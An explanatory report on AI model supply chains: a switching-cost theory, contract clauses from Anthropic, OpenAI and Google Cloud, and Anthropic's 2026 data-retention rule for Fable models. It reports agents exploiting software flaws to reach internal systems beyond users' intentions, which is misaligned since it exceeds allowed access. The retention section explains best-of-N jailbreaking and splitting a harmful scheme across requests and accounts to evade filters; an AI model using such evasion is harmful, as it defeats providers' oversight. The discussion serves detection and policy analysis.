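In the second period the deployer benefits from what it has learned. Its staff know how the old model fails and which prompts work. This divides the cost of adapting the old model again by 1 + *k* × *q*₁, where *k* is the strength of learning. In the basic version of the theory, none of this know-how helps with the rival's model. But the first developer's shared tools and documents do help, and they divide the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + *s*. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee and share as much as they can, so the deployer stays if

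*k* × *q*₁ ≥ *s*.

One of the paper's illustrations uses *r* = 5, *c* = 1, a fee of either 0.5 or 2.5, and openness of at most 1.5. Suppose also that *k* is 0.26 and the first fee is 0.5. If the developer shares nothing, *q*₁ is 2.25, and adapting the rival's model costs the deployer about 59% more than staying. If openness is 1, the deployer builds and learns twice as much, but the rival's model also becomes easier to adapt, and adapting it costs only about 9% more than staying. At 1.5, adapting the rival's model costs slightly less than staying, so the deployer leaves. The developer can raise openness to about 1.41 without losing the deployer.

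How much the developer chooses to share depends on the strength of learning. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same values.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Developer's strategy | First fee | Openness | Deployer's first investment (*q*₁) | Deployer's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Switches |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Stays |

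When learning is weak, keeping the customer is not worth the effort, so the developer shares everything and charges a high fee while it can. When learning is stronger, the developer still charges the high fee but shares much less, to make the rival's model harder to adapt. When learning is stronger still, it charges little at first, because a customer that invests heavily in the model will find it hard to leave.

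A law that forces the developer to share everything can then reduce the total benefit to developers, deployer and users, which Xu and colleagues call the "openness trap". At *k* = 0.26 the developer can no longer keep its customer, so it gives up the low fee and charges 2.5. The deployer's first investment falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Its second rises a little because the rival's model is now easier to adapt, but the total benefit still falls by about 3%. At *k* = 0.25, however, the same law raises the total benefit by about 6%. With these values, the trap exists only for *k* between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range that the theory covers.

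The theory includes no data on real companies and assumes that the two models are about equally capable. A deployer might switch to a much better rival despite its know-how with its current model, and the OECD's figures suggest that better or cheaper models arrive every few months. Some know-how also carries over. For example, an insurer can use its set of test letters with any model. The trap can disappear in an extension of the theory where part of the deployer's experience is useful with the rival's model.

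The theory suggests that developers have a commercial motive for secrecy, in addition to preventing misuse. A developer that fears losing customers has reason to withhold anything that would help them adapt a rival's model. That reason is much weaker for some of the information deployers need for oversight. For example, a history of version changes or a warning that the model can misread dosages helps a hospital supervise the model it has, but hardly helps it adapt another.

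Xu and colleagues suggest a way to measure how hard it is to leave a supplier. Teams with different amounts of experience with one model would do new tasks on that model and on a rival's, to the same standard. If experience saves work only on the familiar model, it makes switching harder for the company. A large deployer could run this test before renewing a contract.

### What the studies measured

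| Study | Prices | Entry | Access | Switching | Deployers' oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, 2024 | Examples of what developers charge | Count of known models | Interviews about data, chips and funding | Interviews with companies | Interviews about what deployers need to know |
| FTC, 2025 | Discounts for partners | Not measured | Developers' access to computing power | Developers' ties to their cloud | Not measured |
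| OECD, June 2026 | Index adjusted for quality | Counts of developers and models | Discussed as a risk | Discussed as a risk | Not measured |
| Xu and colleagues | Fees, in theory | Assumed | Openness, in theory | Cost of leaving, in theory | Not covered |

None of the competition authorities measured how well deployers can oversee the models they rent. The CMA came closest by recording what companies said deployers need, but it did not count how many get it. It also cited Stanford University's transparency index, in which the average score for openness in user interfaces was 85% in 2023. That score covers matters such as whether people know they are talking to a chatbot, but not whether the company running the chatbot knows what its supplier has changed.

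An authority could fill part of this gap by surveying a few hundred deployers. It could ask whether they learned of the last change to their model from the supplier or from their own users, whether they can tell which version answered a request six months ago, and how long they would need to replace the model. If companies with several workable suppliers gave better answers than companies with one, that would be evidence that competition improves oversight. If both groups gave equally poor answers, more competition alone would probably not help.

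## What standard contracts give a deployer

A deployer's rights against its supplier come mostly from a contract the supplier wrote. Companies that buy Claude directly accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* by using Claude. Companies that buy from OpenAI accept a services agreement. The table below uses the May 2025 text of that agreement. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, a page that tracks the agreement, a version dated 1 January 2026 kept the clauses on leaving and on damages and had not changed by late October.

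OpenAI gives US federal agencies a different version of its contract, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026. Google Cloud customers must accept the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which adds rules to their main agreement, before they use the most capable models.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, US agencies | Google Cloud addendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed terms | 30 days' notice; none if the law changes | 30 days if OpenAI considers the change material | Material changes need both signatures | 30 days before an available feature comes under the addendum |
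| Model retirement | At least 60 days | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | No material reduction in service without consent | Google sets dates for the Claude models it manages |
| Grounds for suspension | Suspected breach, attack, legal bar, materially higher cost, failure of a supplier | Legal duty, breach, security emergency | Legal duty, security emergency | Unresolved, repeated or severe misuse |
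| Audit | None in the main terms | Copy of a security audit report once a year | Same | Adds none |
| Testing and rival products | No reverse engineering, copying or competing products | No reverse engineering, bypassing safeguards or training rival models | Same | Adds no limits |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Same, with more exceptions | Main agreement applies |
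| Disputes | Arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco | Arbitration in San Francisco or remotely | Federal procedure for contract disputes | Main agreement applies |

### When a bank's validated model retires

Suppose a bank uses Claude Opus 4.5 to sort customers' complaints. It first tested the model on thousands of old complaints, compared the results with its staff's decisions and recorded the evidence. On 23 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers that the model would stop working on 22 January 2027. If the bank needs 100 days to repeat its tests on a newer model, it will finish on 3 March. For 40 days it will have to use a model it has not validated or sort the complaints by hand.

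Anthropic gave customers about six months' notice when it retired Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. But in all six rounds of retirements it has announced since December 2025, it has given between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones.

A bank can start preparing before the formal notice, because Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for nearly every active model. For Fable 5, that date is 9 June 2027, a year after its launch. The bank may still have to redesign its tests, because Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject requests that change the "temperature", a setting that controls how much answers vary. A bank that lowered the temperature to get more consistent answers has to find another way to get them.

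OpenAI promises more time but does not always give it. It gave customers exactly six months to leave GPT-5, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for these two in its list of retirements. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". It is unclear whether customers could enforce the six months. OpenAI guarantees in its services agreement that the service will match its published documentation in all material respects. The notice policy appears in that documentation, so a customer could argue that OpenAI had broken the contract.

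OpenAI has also set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard, a tool for testing models, and told customers to move to another tool, Promptfoo.

Other suppliers offer longer periods. Microsoft's *Model retirements* sets a minimum life of 12 months for each generally available OpenAI model on Azure, and existing customers can keep using it for another six. AWS gives six months' notice for most models on Bedrock. A bank that wants longer notice can therefore choose a different supplier, so concentration cannot be the whole reason for short notice. Anthropic cut its notice to about two months while rivals offered more, which suggests that few buyers choose a model on this basis.

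Access to the same model can also end on different dates in different products. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February after giving users 15 days' notice. Business customers kept another model, GPT-4o, in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). GitHub gave notice on 7 May that it would remove GPT-4.1 from Copilot, its programming assistant (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1*, 2026), and confirmed the removal on 2 June (*GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026). Software that calls OpenAI's API can use GPT-4.1 until January 2027.

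These retirement dates can confuse customers. Patel (2026), a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, asked on Microsoft's forum whether a retirement notice also applied to Azure, because Patel had to replace the model "before my prod goes down". The accepted answer was that ChatGPT and Azure have separate schedules and that only Azure's applied to Patel's system.

### Changed terms and the way out

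Anthropic can change its terms by posting the new text on its website, and the change takes effect 30 days later. A customer that does not check the page may miss the change. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that it considers material and applies other changes as soon as it posts them. Customers who keep using the service accept the new terms.

If an OpenAI customer gets an order form that both companies sign, later changes to the contract terms do not apply to that order unless the law requires them or they concern newer features. A customer that buys through OpenAI's website does not have this protection.

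Some terms make the deployer responsible for oversight without giving it more information. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, require customers who use AI agents (programs that act on their behalf) to supervise them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. Customers must also set limits and review what the agents do and write. An insurer whose agent sends 10,000 letters a day, for example, has to decide for itself how many to read. If a claimant complains, OpenAI can point out that the insurer was responsible for supervision.

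When an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer by email. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it leaves. A bank could hardly rerun its tests in that time, let alone choose a new supplier.

Leaving may also be expensive. A customer that committed to a minimum spend must pay the unpaid part when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". OpenAI's agreement does not make clear whether a reduced service counts as cause. A bank that committed to $1.2 million and has paid $400,000 could therefore owe the remaining $800,000 for a service it no longer wants.

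Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer can leave at any time and for any reason. Anthropic can also drop a customer without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice, half the notice it gives before retiring a model. OpenAI's agreement gives neither side such a right, so its customers are harder to drop but may also find it harder to leave.

### Suspension

If an attacker steals a nurse's login and uses the hospital's account to write malicious software, OpenAI's agreement lets OpenAI ask the hospital to block that user. If the hospital is slow, OpenAI can block the user directly. OpenAI can also suspend the whole service if the emergency requires it, but must make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow and restore access promptly.

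Anthropic can suspend all or part of the service, including a program that sorts emergency referrals. It may well block only the stolen login, but its terms do not require this. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the cause is resolved. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

Anthropic can also suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong, for example if serving the customer would become materially more expensive or if one of Anthropic's own suppliers cut it off. A hospital cannot prevent either event, so it needs another way to sort referrals.

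### Auditing and testing

An OpenAI customer can ask once a year for an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security. Anthropic's main terms give customers no right to audit, though European data protection law separately entitles them to check how a supplier handles personal data on their behalf. An insurer could not use either kind of check to find out whether a model has become worse at reading Polish handwriting.

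An annual report can also come too late to reveal a failure in the customer's records. In November 2025 OpenAI split one of its systems into smaller services and left out a setting needed to publish audit logs, which record events in a customer's account, so some events never reached the logs. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught the problem. OpenAI learned of the missing events from a customer and opened an incident on 19 February 2026. A company investigating who had changed its account settings during that period might have found gaps in the evidence.

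By contrast, Anthropic's customers must cooperate with its reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic (2024) had already put the same duty into separate terms for customers who bought Claude through Google Cloud. Neither set of terms gives the customer a matching right to ask why the model's behaviour has changed.

Both companies make customers responsible for checking whether answers suit their purpose, but they also restrict some tests. Both prohibit reverse engineering, and OpenAI forbids customers to bypass its safety measures. A bank's security team could breach the contract by testing whether a clever message can make its customer chatbot ignore those measures, even though attackers will try the same thing.

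The rules against rival products can also make it harder for a customer to prepare a backup. An insurer with two years of Claude's summaries could use them to train a small model that runs on its own machines. Anthropic forbids customers to use its service to build competing products or train competing models, and it is unclear whether a private claims model competes with Claude. OpenAI expressly permits models that mainly sort or classify data, if the customer does not distribute them. That would cover a model that sorts letters but probably not one that summarises them. Providers have good reason to stop rivals from copying their models cheaply, but these rules make one of the cheapest backups legally risky and so raise the cost of switching.

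### Who pays when something goes wrong

Suppose an insurer pays OpenAI $60,000 a year, and an update makes the model misread dosages in doctors' letters. As a result, the insurer pays out $2 million on claims it should have rejected. Under the agreement's liability cap, it can recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss, and it may recover nothing if the payouts count as indirect losses, which the agreement excludes. The cap does not apply if the insurer proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

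Anthropic's cap is the same, and its only stated exception is each side's duty to cover certain legal claims against the other. The contract also excludes liability for the cost of buying a substitute, which is the expense a customer is most likely to face when the service stops.

If an injured claimant sues OpenAI over a decision by the insurer's software, the insurer must pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. The cap does not limit this duty, and the clause makes no exception for errors in the model. Anthropic requires its customers to cover only claims about the data they supplied or about uses that break its rules. Both companies protect customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property.

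Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes to private arbitration, Anthropic after 45 days of informal talks and OpenAI after 60. Both rule out class actions, so forty hospitals affected by the same fault would each have to bring their own case. OpenAI's rules do allow an arbitrator to hear similar cases together when at least 25 customers use the same or similar lawyers. Arbitrators do not normally publish their decisions, so even if one hospital wins, others may not learn of the fault.

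Liability caps and arbitration clauses are common in contracts for ordinary business software, which often has many sellers, so finding them in both companies' terms is weak evidence that the small number of AI suppliers caused them. The small number matters more when a customer wants to avoid these clauses, because the nearest rival offers much the same terms.

### Buying through a cloud platform

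A customer that buys Claude on Google Cloud has to follow both Google's and Anthropic's rules. Google applies Anthropic's commercial terms to the use of Claude unless the customer has another agreement with Anthropic. Google's addendum lets Google store and review what customers send to the most capable models, and the addendum overrides the customer's main agreement with Google where the two conflict. Google can suspend customers whose use looks abusive.

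One employee with the right permission and the authority to bind the company can accept the addendum for a whole project by clicking a button. An insurer's legal department may learn of it only afterwards. Google lets administrators restrict the permission, so a company can decide in advance who may accept.

If Claude's answers get worse, the insurer's complaint falls under Anthropic's terms, which don't guarantee that the answers are accurate. If Google suspends the account, the insurer has to complain to Google. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, and the model's retirement date depends on which one the insurer bought. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API before it retires a model, but it tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves.

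Buying through a reseller adds another contract. Google requires resellers to pass the addendum's duties on to most of their customers and to give Google the right to enforce them directly. The addendum gives these customers no matching right against Google. OpenAI's agreement also excludes third-party rights, so a hospital that buys software built on GPT models cannot enforce the vendor's contract with OpenAI. The hospital's claim is against the vendor, whose own claim against OpenAI is subject to the cap.

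Vendors do not always protect their customers when a model is retired, either. Make, a platform on which companies build automated workflows, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two old Claude models would fail after that date. Users had to find and replace the models themselves.

### Four kinds of remedy

The paper on redress in AI supply chains presented at the FAccT conference in 2025, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguishes four responses to harm:

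- Recourse stops the harm.
- Repair corrects it and tries to return the injured party to its earlier position.
- Reparation compensates for it.
- Prevention reduces the risk before any harm happens.

A remedy must be technically and legally possible, and the companies involved must agree to it or be pressured enough to accept it. By this measure, the standard contracts offer deployers more recourse than any other kind of remedy, because a deployer can always stop sending requests. They offer little repair, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to restore an earlier version of a model or to correct a fault that matters to one customer. The liability cap limits reparation, and the contracts help with prevention mainly by giving advance notice of a model's retirement.

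The paper describes an imaginary hospital system in which one company's program turns doctors' speech into text and another's uses the resulting records to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that is better overall but mishears some medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The sepsis program becomes less accurate, and several hospitals drop it, but its maker may not know that the speech program exists.

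If one company owns the whole chain, it can trace and fix the fault, but on its own schedule and with little reason to admit blame or pay. If one company controls the models but an independent company runs the patient records system, the records company may notice harmful changes and press for repairs. The hospital may still have to give up a whole bundle of products to get rid of one faulty part.

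In a market of many small companies, refunds are likely and the hospital can easily switch to another sepsis program. But that program may use the same faulty speech records, and the companies may know too little about each other to find the cause. More competition improves the hospital's bargaining position but may make the fault harder to trace. This case is a thought experiment, with no data on how often any of this happens.

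The paper also argues that model providers can insist on one-sided liability terms because they face little competition. The US government's contract with OpenAI is a partial test of this claim, since few buyers are larger.

### What large buyers obtain

US agencies get considerably better terms from OpenAI than companies that buy online. OpenAI cannot make material changes to the agreement, or materially reduce the service, without the government's consent. It refunds unused fees if it discontinues a service. Disputes do not go to arbitration, and OpenAI must keep working until they are resolved. Agencies do not have to cover OpenAI's legal costs when someone sues it. The cap on damages does not apply to fraud, or to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence.

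But the contract does not give the agencies everything a deployer would want for oversight, such as the right to inspect the model or to have an old version restored. They receive the same annual security report as other customers and accept the same ban on reverse engineering. A copy of Anthropic's terms published by Carahsoft, a company that resells software to the US government, also keeps the ban on competing products.

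According to the contract's addendum for government customers, OpenAI changed its standard terms because some of them conflicted with procurement law, so the government's size was not the main reason it got better terms. A private company that spent as much would have to bargain for the same protections. This counts against the idea that size alone secures good terms, though large buyers may have won concessions in private contracts that outsiders can't read.

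Some benefits of negotiated contracts are publicly known. By default, Google does not log and review suspicious prompts that Google Cloud customers with a master agreement send to most of Google's own models. OpenAI sometimes lets customers keep a model past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, but they have to ask its sales team. A bank that can afford this could finish validating the replacement model before switching.

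### Model clauses and the Data Act

Smaller buyers can use clauses that others have drafted. The EU has model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to document the system, keep logs, support human supervision and allow audits. The clauses are voluntary and leave matters such as liability to the rest of the contract.

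A city council could attach standard clauses to a contract for software that assesses benefit claims. If the vendor rents its model from OpenAI, it can document its own software and open its own records, but it cannot offer the council an audit of a model it has no right to inspect. OpenAI has no obligation to the council.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects companies of any size against some unfair terms that another company imposes on them. An unfair term does not bind the company it was imposed on. The rule covers terms on data access and use, and on liability for breaking duties that concern data. A term is always unfair if its object or effect is to exclude or limit liability for intentional acts or gross negligence. Anthropic's liability cap makes no exception for either, although it applies only as far as the law allows. If Anthropic leaked an EU insurer's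 claims letters through gross negligence, the insurer would have a strong argument that the cap did not apply.

The act also presumes that a term is unfair if it lets the company that imposed it end the contract at unreasonably short notice. Whether notice is unreasonably short depends partly on whether the customer could reasonably switch to a comparable service, so thirty days may be enough for an insurer with five workable models but too little for one with a single supplier. The rule concerns data, so it is uncertain how far it helps the user of a rented model. It would probably cover an insurer's access to its stored prompts and answers more readily than the retirement of a model.

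Customers can easily lose this protection. A term counts as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it and could not influence its content, so an insurer that clicks "accept" without negotiating may have no claim. Before accepting, it should ask the supplier in writing for longer notice or a higher cap, even if it expects a refusal, and keep the reply. In a dispute, the supplier has to prove that it did not impose the term.

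## Claude Fable 5 and the end of zero data retention

Until June 2026, a company that sent confidential text to Claude could often get zero data retention, which means that the supplier discards the prompt and the answer once it has served the request. AWS also assured Amazon Bedrock customers that their text stayed inside its systems and that the model's developer never saw it. Anthropic ended both arrangements for its most capable models when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and required every prompt and answer for the new model to be stored for 30 days on every cloud that offered it.

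The rule applies to any model that Anthropic designates a "Covered Model" because of its abilities. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the matching versions of Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept their previous terms, so customers that objected to the rule could keep using them.

To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to choose a setting that let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. In its launch announcement, AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary" and that Anthropic required human review.

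Anthropic put some limits on that review. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in some cases, such as when an automatic system flags something, and they cannot alter the log of what they opened. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

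### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Anthropic's reason is that some misuse can be detected only across many exchanges. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 400 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record cannot detect that all 400 came from one customer.

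A provider could catch this attack by counting blocked requests, without keeping any text, but other schemes are harder to catch that way. An attacker might use different accounts to ask for a list of a company's servers on Monday, a program that copies files on Wednesday and a polite letter demanding money on Friday. None of these requests looks alarming alone, so a system has to compare their contents to detect the extortion. Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion as examples of such schemes, along with the use of stolen customer logins, which is hard to spot without a record of what the customer normally does.

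OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some serious risks may become visible only across multiple interactions, as it wrote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August. But it previewed a different solution, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A provider can therefore accept Anthropic's reason for retaining data and still doubt that it needs to keep its customers' text.

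### What customers objected to

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, wrote a critique for Securosis the day after the launch. He argued that companies had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the model developers, and that without this neutrality it was "first-party Anthropic, but with fewer features". He also objected that the new setting appeared without warning, at the same moment as the model. Anyone with the right key could change it for a whole account with one command. Bedrock's newer endpoint recorded the change under a different name from other Bedrock events, so a company's security tools could miss it. Administrators could block the setting across an organisation, but AWS had not published the instructions at launch.

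In the United States, a health organisation generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient data on its behalf. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter whose organisation used Bedrock because it had such an agreement with AWS, but had none with Anthropic. The organisation could not lawfully use Fable 5 for patient data until somebody settled whether it needed a second agreement.

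European companies would have had to add Anthropic to the list of suppliers that handle their customers' data, amend contracts and check their legal basis for each use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets a supplier store personal data if the customer has a legal basis and a suitable contract. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) therefore goes too far in reporting that storage of this kind violates the GDPR. Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. AWS is American too, so European text on Bedrock was already subject to US law, but under zero retention there was normally no stored text to demand.

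Several of these objections come from one researcher and a few anonymous commenters, but larger companies shared the concern. On 10 June, the day after launch, Microsoft was reported to be limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Anthropic later acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required retention.

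### Bedrock's settings since September

Fable 5 became unavailable on every cloud on 12 June after a US export control order, and returned in July. In Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026), a developer found that Bedrock customers still had to allow data sharing with Anthropic on 5 July. By the start of September, when Fable 5.1 was released, AWS had added a setting that keeps the text inside its own systems, so that Anthropic receives none of it and AWS staff carry out any human review.

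It is unclear whether the text had left AWS before then. Farris noticed in June that AWS told customers their data would leave its boundary, while Anthropic stated on its support page that the data would stay in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if the text was stored on AWS's machines and Anthropic's reviewers read it there.

Bedrock's scale of retention settings now has four steps, from strictest to loosest:

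- **None:** nobody stores anything.
- **Default:** the model's own rule applies, and the developer receives nothing.
- **AWS review:** AWS may store the text and its staff may read it.
- **Provider data share:** the June setting, which AWS still accepts but no longer uses to share anything.

A setting permits AWS to store text, but AWS stores it only for models that require storage. If an insurer allows AWS review, AWS stores the text the insurer sends to Fable 5.2 but not the text it sends to Opus 4.8, which doesn't require storage.

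These settings apply separately in each AWS region (a group of data centres), so an insurer that chooses "none" in Stockholm has not chosen it in Virginia. If the insurer lets AWS send requests to other regions when one is busy, AWS stores the text wherever it processes the request. An administrator can set an organisation-wide rule that bans all storage, or one that allows automatic checks but bans human review, and either rule blocks Fable.

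AWS's documents differ on what its staff may read. In early November, its abuse detection page limited human review to traffic that a classifier had flagged. Its data retention page allows review of any request to a model such as Fable 5. An insurer would be wise to plan for the broader access.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced a way for some customers to avoid having the company store their text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the text in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that the system opened to customers on 23 November.

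Automatic systems scan a rolling window of a bank's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen logins or attempts to develop cyberattacks. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which the bank's security team can collect. The report contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the exchanges in the bank's own storage and decide what to do. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company reads the text. The cloud company runs the scanning on Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages. Microsoft's platform does not support the system yet.

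The customer still has to keep its data for 30 days, a person familiar with the plan told Reuters in August. The supplier therefore no longer stores the data, but the customer holds an extra copy of every exchange. An insurer that deletes a claimant's file on request has to account for that copy too. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, and the cloud company bills the customer for storage. A million short letters would cost very little to store, but an AI agent that reads whole databases would produce far more data.

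Access depends on Anthropic's approval. Companies apply through a form, but completing it does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. The published criteria are vague, mentioning only organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it difficult to let Anthropic store their data. In October, AWS told customers that Anthropic decided who could have zero retention for Claude. By late November, it was telling them to ask AWS, but they had to be eligible for Anthropic's programme.

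Until the new system is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. On Bedrock this exemption runs to 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automatic checks. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption earlier. In its November text, AWS still described customer-held keys and storage as plans.

The exemption covers only a customer's "own internal business applications". A bank whose staff use Fable to summarise contracts seems to qualify. A small clinic that buys its records software from a vendor gets zero retention only if the vendor's terms with Anthropic allow it to pass the exemption on. The clinic may have stricter confidentiality duties than the bank but no relationship with Anthropic through which to request the exemption.

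### Google Cloud and OpenAI's models

Google Cloud's Advanced AI Safety Addendum contains similar storage rules. Administrators can block the addendum by restricting who may accept it or by disabling the models, but an organization that refuses it cannot use the models.

Google Cloud also applies the addendum to OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, so Google logs everything customers send to them, whereas AWS keeps only flagged traffic.

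| Model and cloud | What the supplier stores by default | Who may read it | Route to zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Bedrock, June 2026 | Everything, 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers | None |
| Fable on Bedrock, since September | Everything, up to 30 days | AWS staff | Eligibility for Anthropic's programme |
| Fable on Google Cloud | Everything, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | Anthropic's approval |
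| GPT Sol on Google Cloud | Everything, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | OpenAI's approval, if offered |
| GPT Sol on Bedrock | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Automatic systems | Request through AWS |

An insurer that rents GPT Sol is therefore treated differently depending on its cloud. Either OpenAI agreed different terms with the two companies, or Google chose to store more than OpenAI needed. Either way, a customer can get better terms by changing clouds, which it could not do with Fable in June.

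Google's terms for one of its own restricted models are less strict. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may also log prompts and answers for 30 days, but the logs stay inside the customer's environment, and customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review. Under the addendum for Claude Fable 5, Google Cloud stores the text outside the customer's account and may have its staff read it. The difference may reflect what Anthropic requires, but it makes Google's own model easier for a bank's lawyers to approve. In its principle of fair dealing, the CMA warns against companies favouring their own products.

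In late November, Google's documentation also still required customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, although Anthropic's guidance states that the data stays in Google Cloud. Customers have to ask which is correct, as Bedrock customers did in June.

### What the provider and the customer can see

Data retention can help a deployer detect misuse of its account. Suppose a thief uses a hospital's stolen API key to write malicious software. The hospital's log records valid requests under a valid key, and nobody may look at it for weeks. A provider that retains the requests can compare them with the hospital's usual work, so it has a better chance of noticing.

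In exchange, the hospital gives up control over how long copies of its patients' letters are kept and who may open them, and it has to explain the arrangement to patients and regulators. Under the standard rule, it has no right to see what the monitoring finds. The provider could learn that the hospital's AI agent had tried to break into a database, and the hospital might find out only if the provider chose to say so.

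The new safeguards improve on this because they send warnings to the customer. Pogorelec reports that they cover agents that act beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to reach an internal system. A bank supervising hundreds of agents would want to know about such behavior, and few banks could build an equally good detector themselves. In this case the provider's knowledge of its model helps the deployer oversee its agents, though it doesn't help catch faults such as misread letters.

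Sending the warnings to the customer works badly if the customer is a criminal, such as a fraud ring posing as a consultancy. Anthropic's live filters and usage policy enforcement still apply to these customers, which limits the danger, and the case-by-case approval probably exists partly to keep criminals out. It would be hard to offer the same terms to every small company that signed up online. According to Anthropic, security teams that want wider permission to use Claude for cybersecurity work must also accept retention, unless they already have an exemption.

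It is also unclear how much the provider can still detect across customers. A criminal group might spread an attack over stolen accounts at 20 companies, each with its own storage. Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts" but does not say whether that includes accounts at different companies. If it does not, each company might receive a weak warning or none, and nobody would see the whole attack.

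### Did customers change the rule?

One reading of these events is that Anthropic imposed a term that customers had to accept if they wanted to use the model. The launch fits this reading well, since Bedrock offered only one setting, customers got no notice, and the same storage rule applied on every cloud. Six months later, 30-day storage is still the default for every Fable model, and Anthropic decides which customers are exempt.

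The other reading is that customers and a cloud company forced a change within months. Willing presents the September announcement as a reversal after pushback from businesses. The announcement came 12 weeks after the launch, and Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Wells Fargo describes the bargain in the announcement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." AWS (2026) says it built the system in partnership with Anthropic.

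OpenAI's preview appeared 13 days before Anthropic's announcement, which suggests that competition mattered as well. But the person who spoke to Reuters the day after the preview said that Anthropic had been working on its changes for months. If so, OpenAI may have influenced the timing but not the idea. The work may have begun before June, in which case Anthropic had always meant the original rule to be temporary, and customers influenced the new rule but didn't force Anthropic to replace the old one.

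The public evidence for the second reading is strongest for large, regulated companies, which had lawyers, a trade group and direct access to Anthropic. A small insurer got less, though it did benefit when AWS stopped sending Fable data to Anthropic, because that change covered all Bedrock customers, including those that had not complained. If AWS insisted on the change to protect Bedrock's reputation, a strong cloud company can sometimes bargain for customers too small to do it themselves.

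The records that would settle this are private. Anthropic's plans from before 9 June would show whether it already intended to offer customer-held storage. Its messages with AWS between July and September would show who asked for the change on Bedrock. Sales figures would show how many zero-retention customers stayed on Opus 4.8 or moved to another provider, and so how much money the rule was costing. A competition authority could demand these records, as the FTC demanded the partnership contracts.

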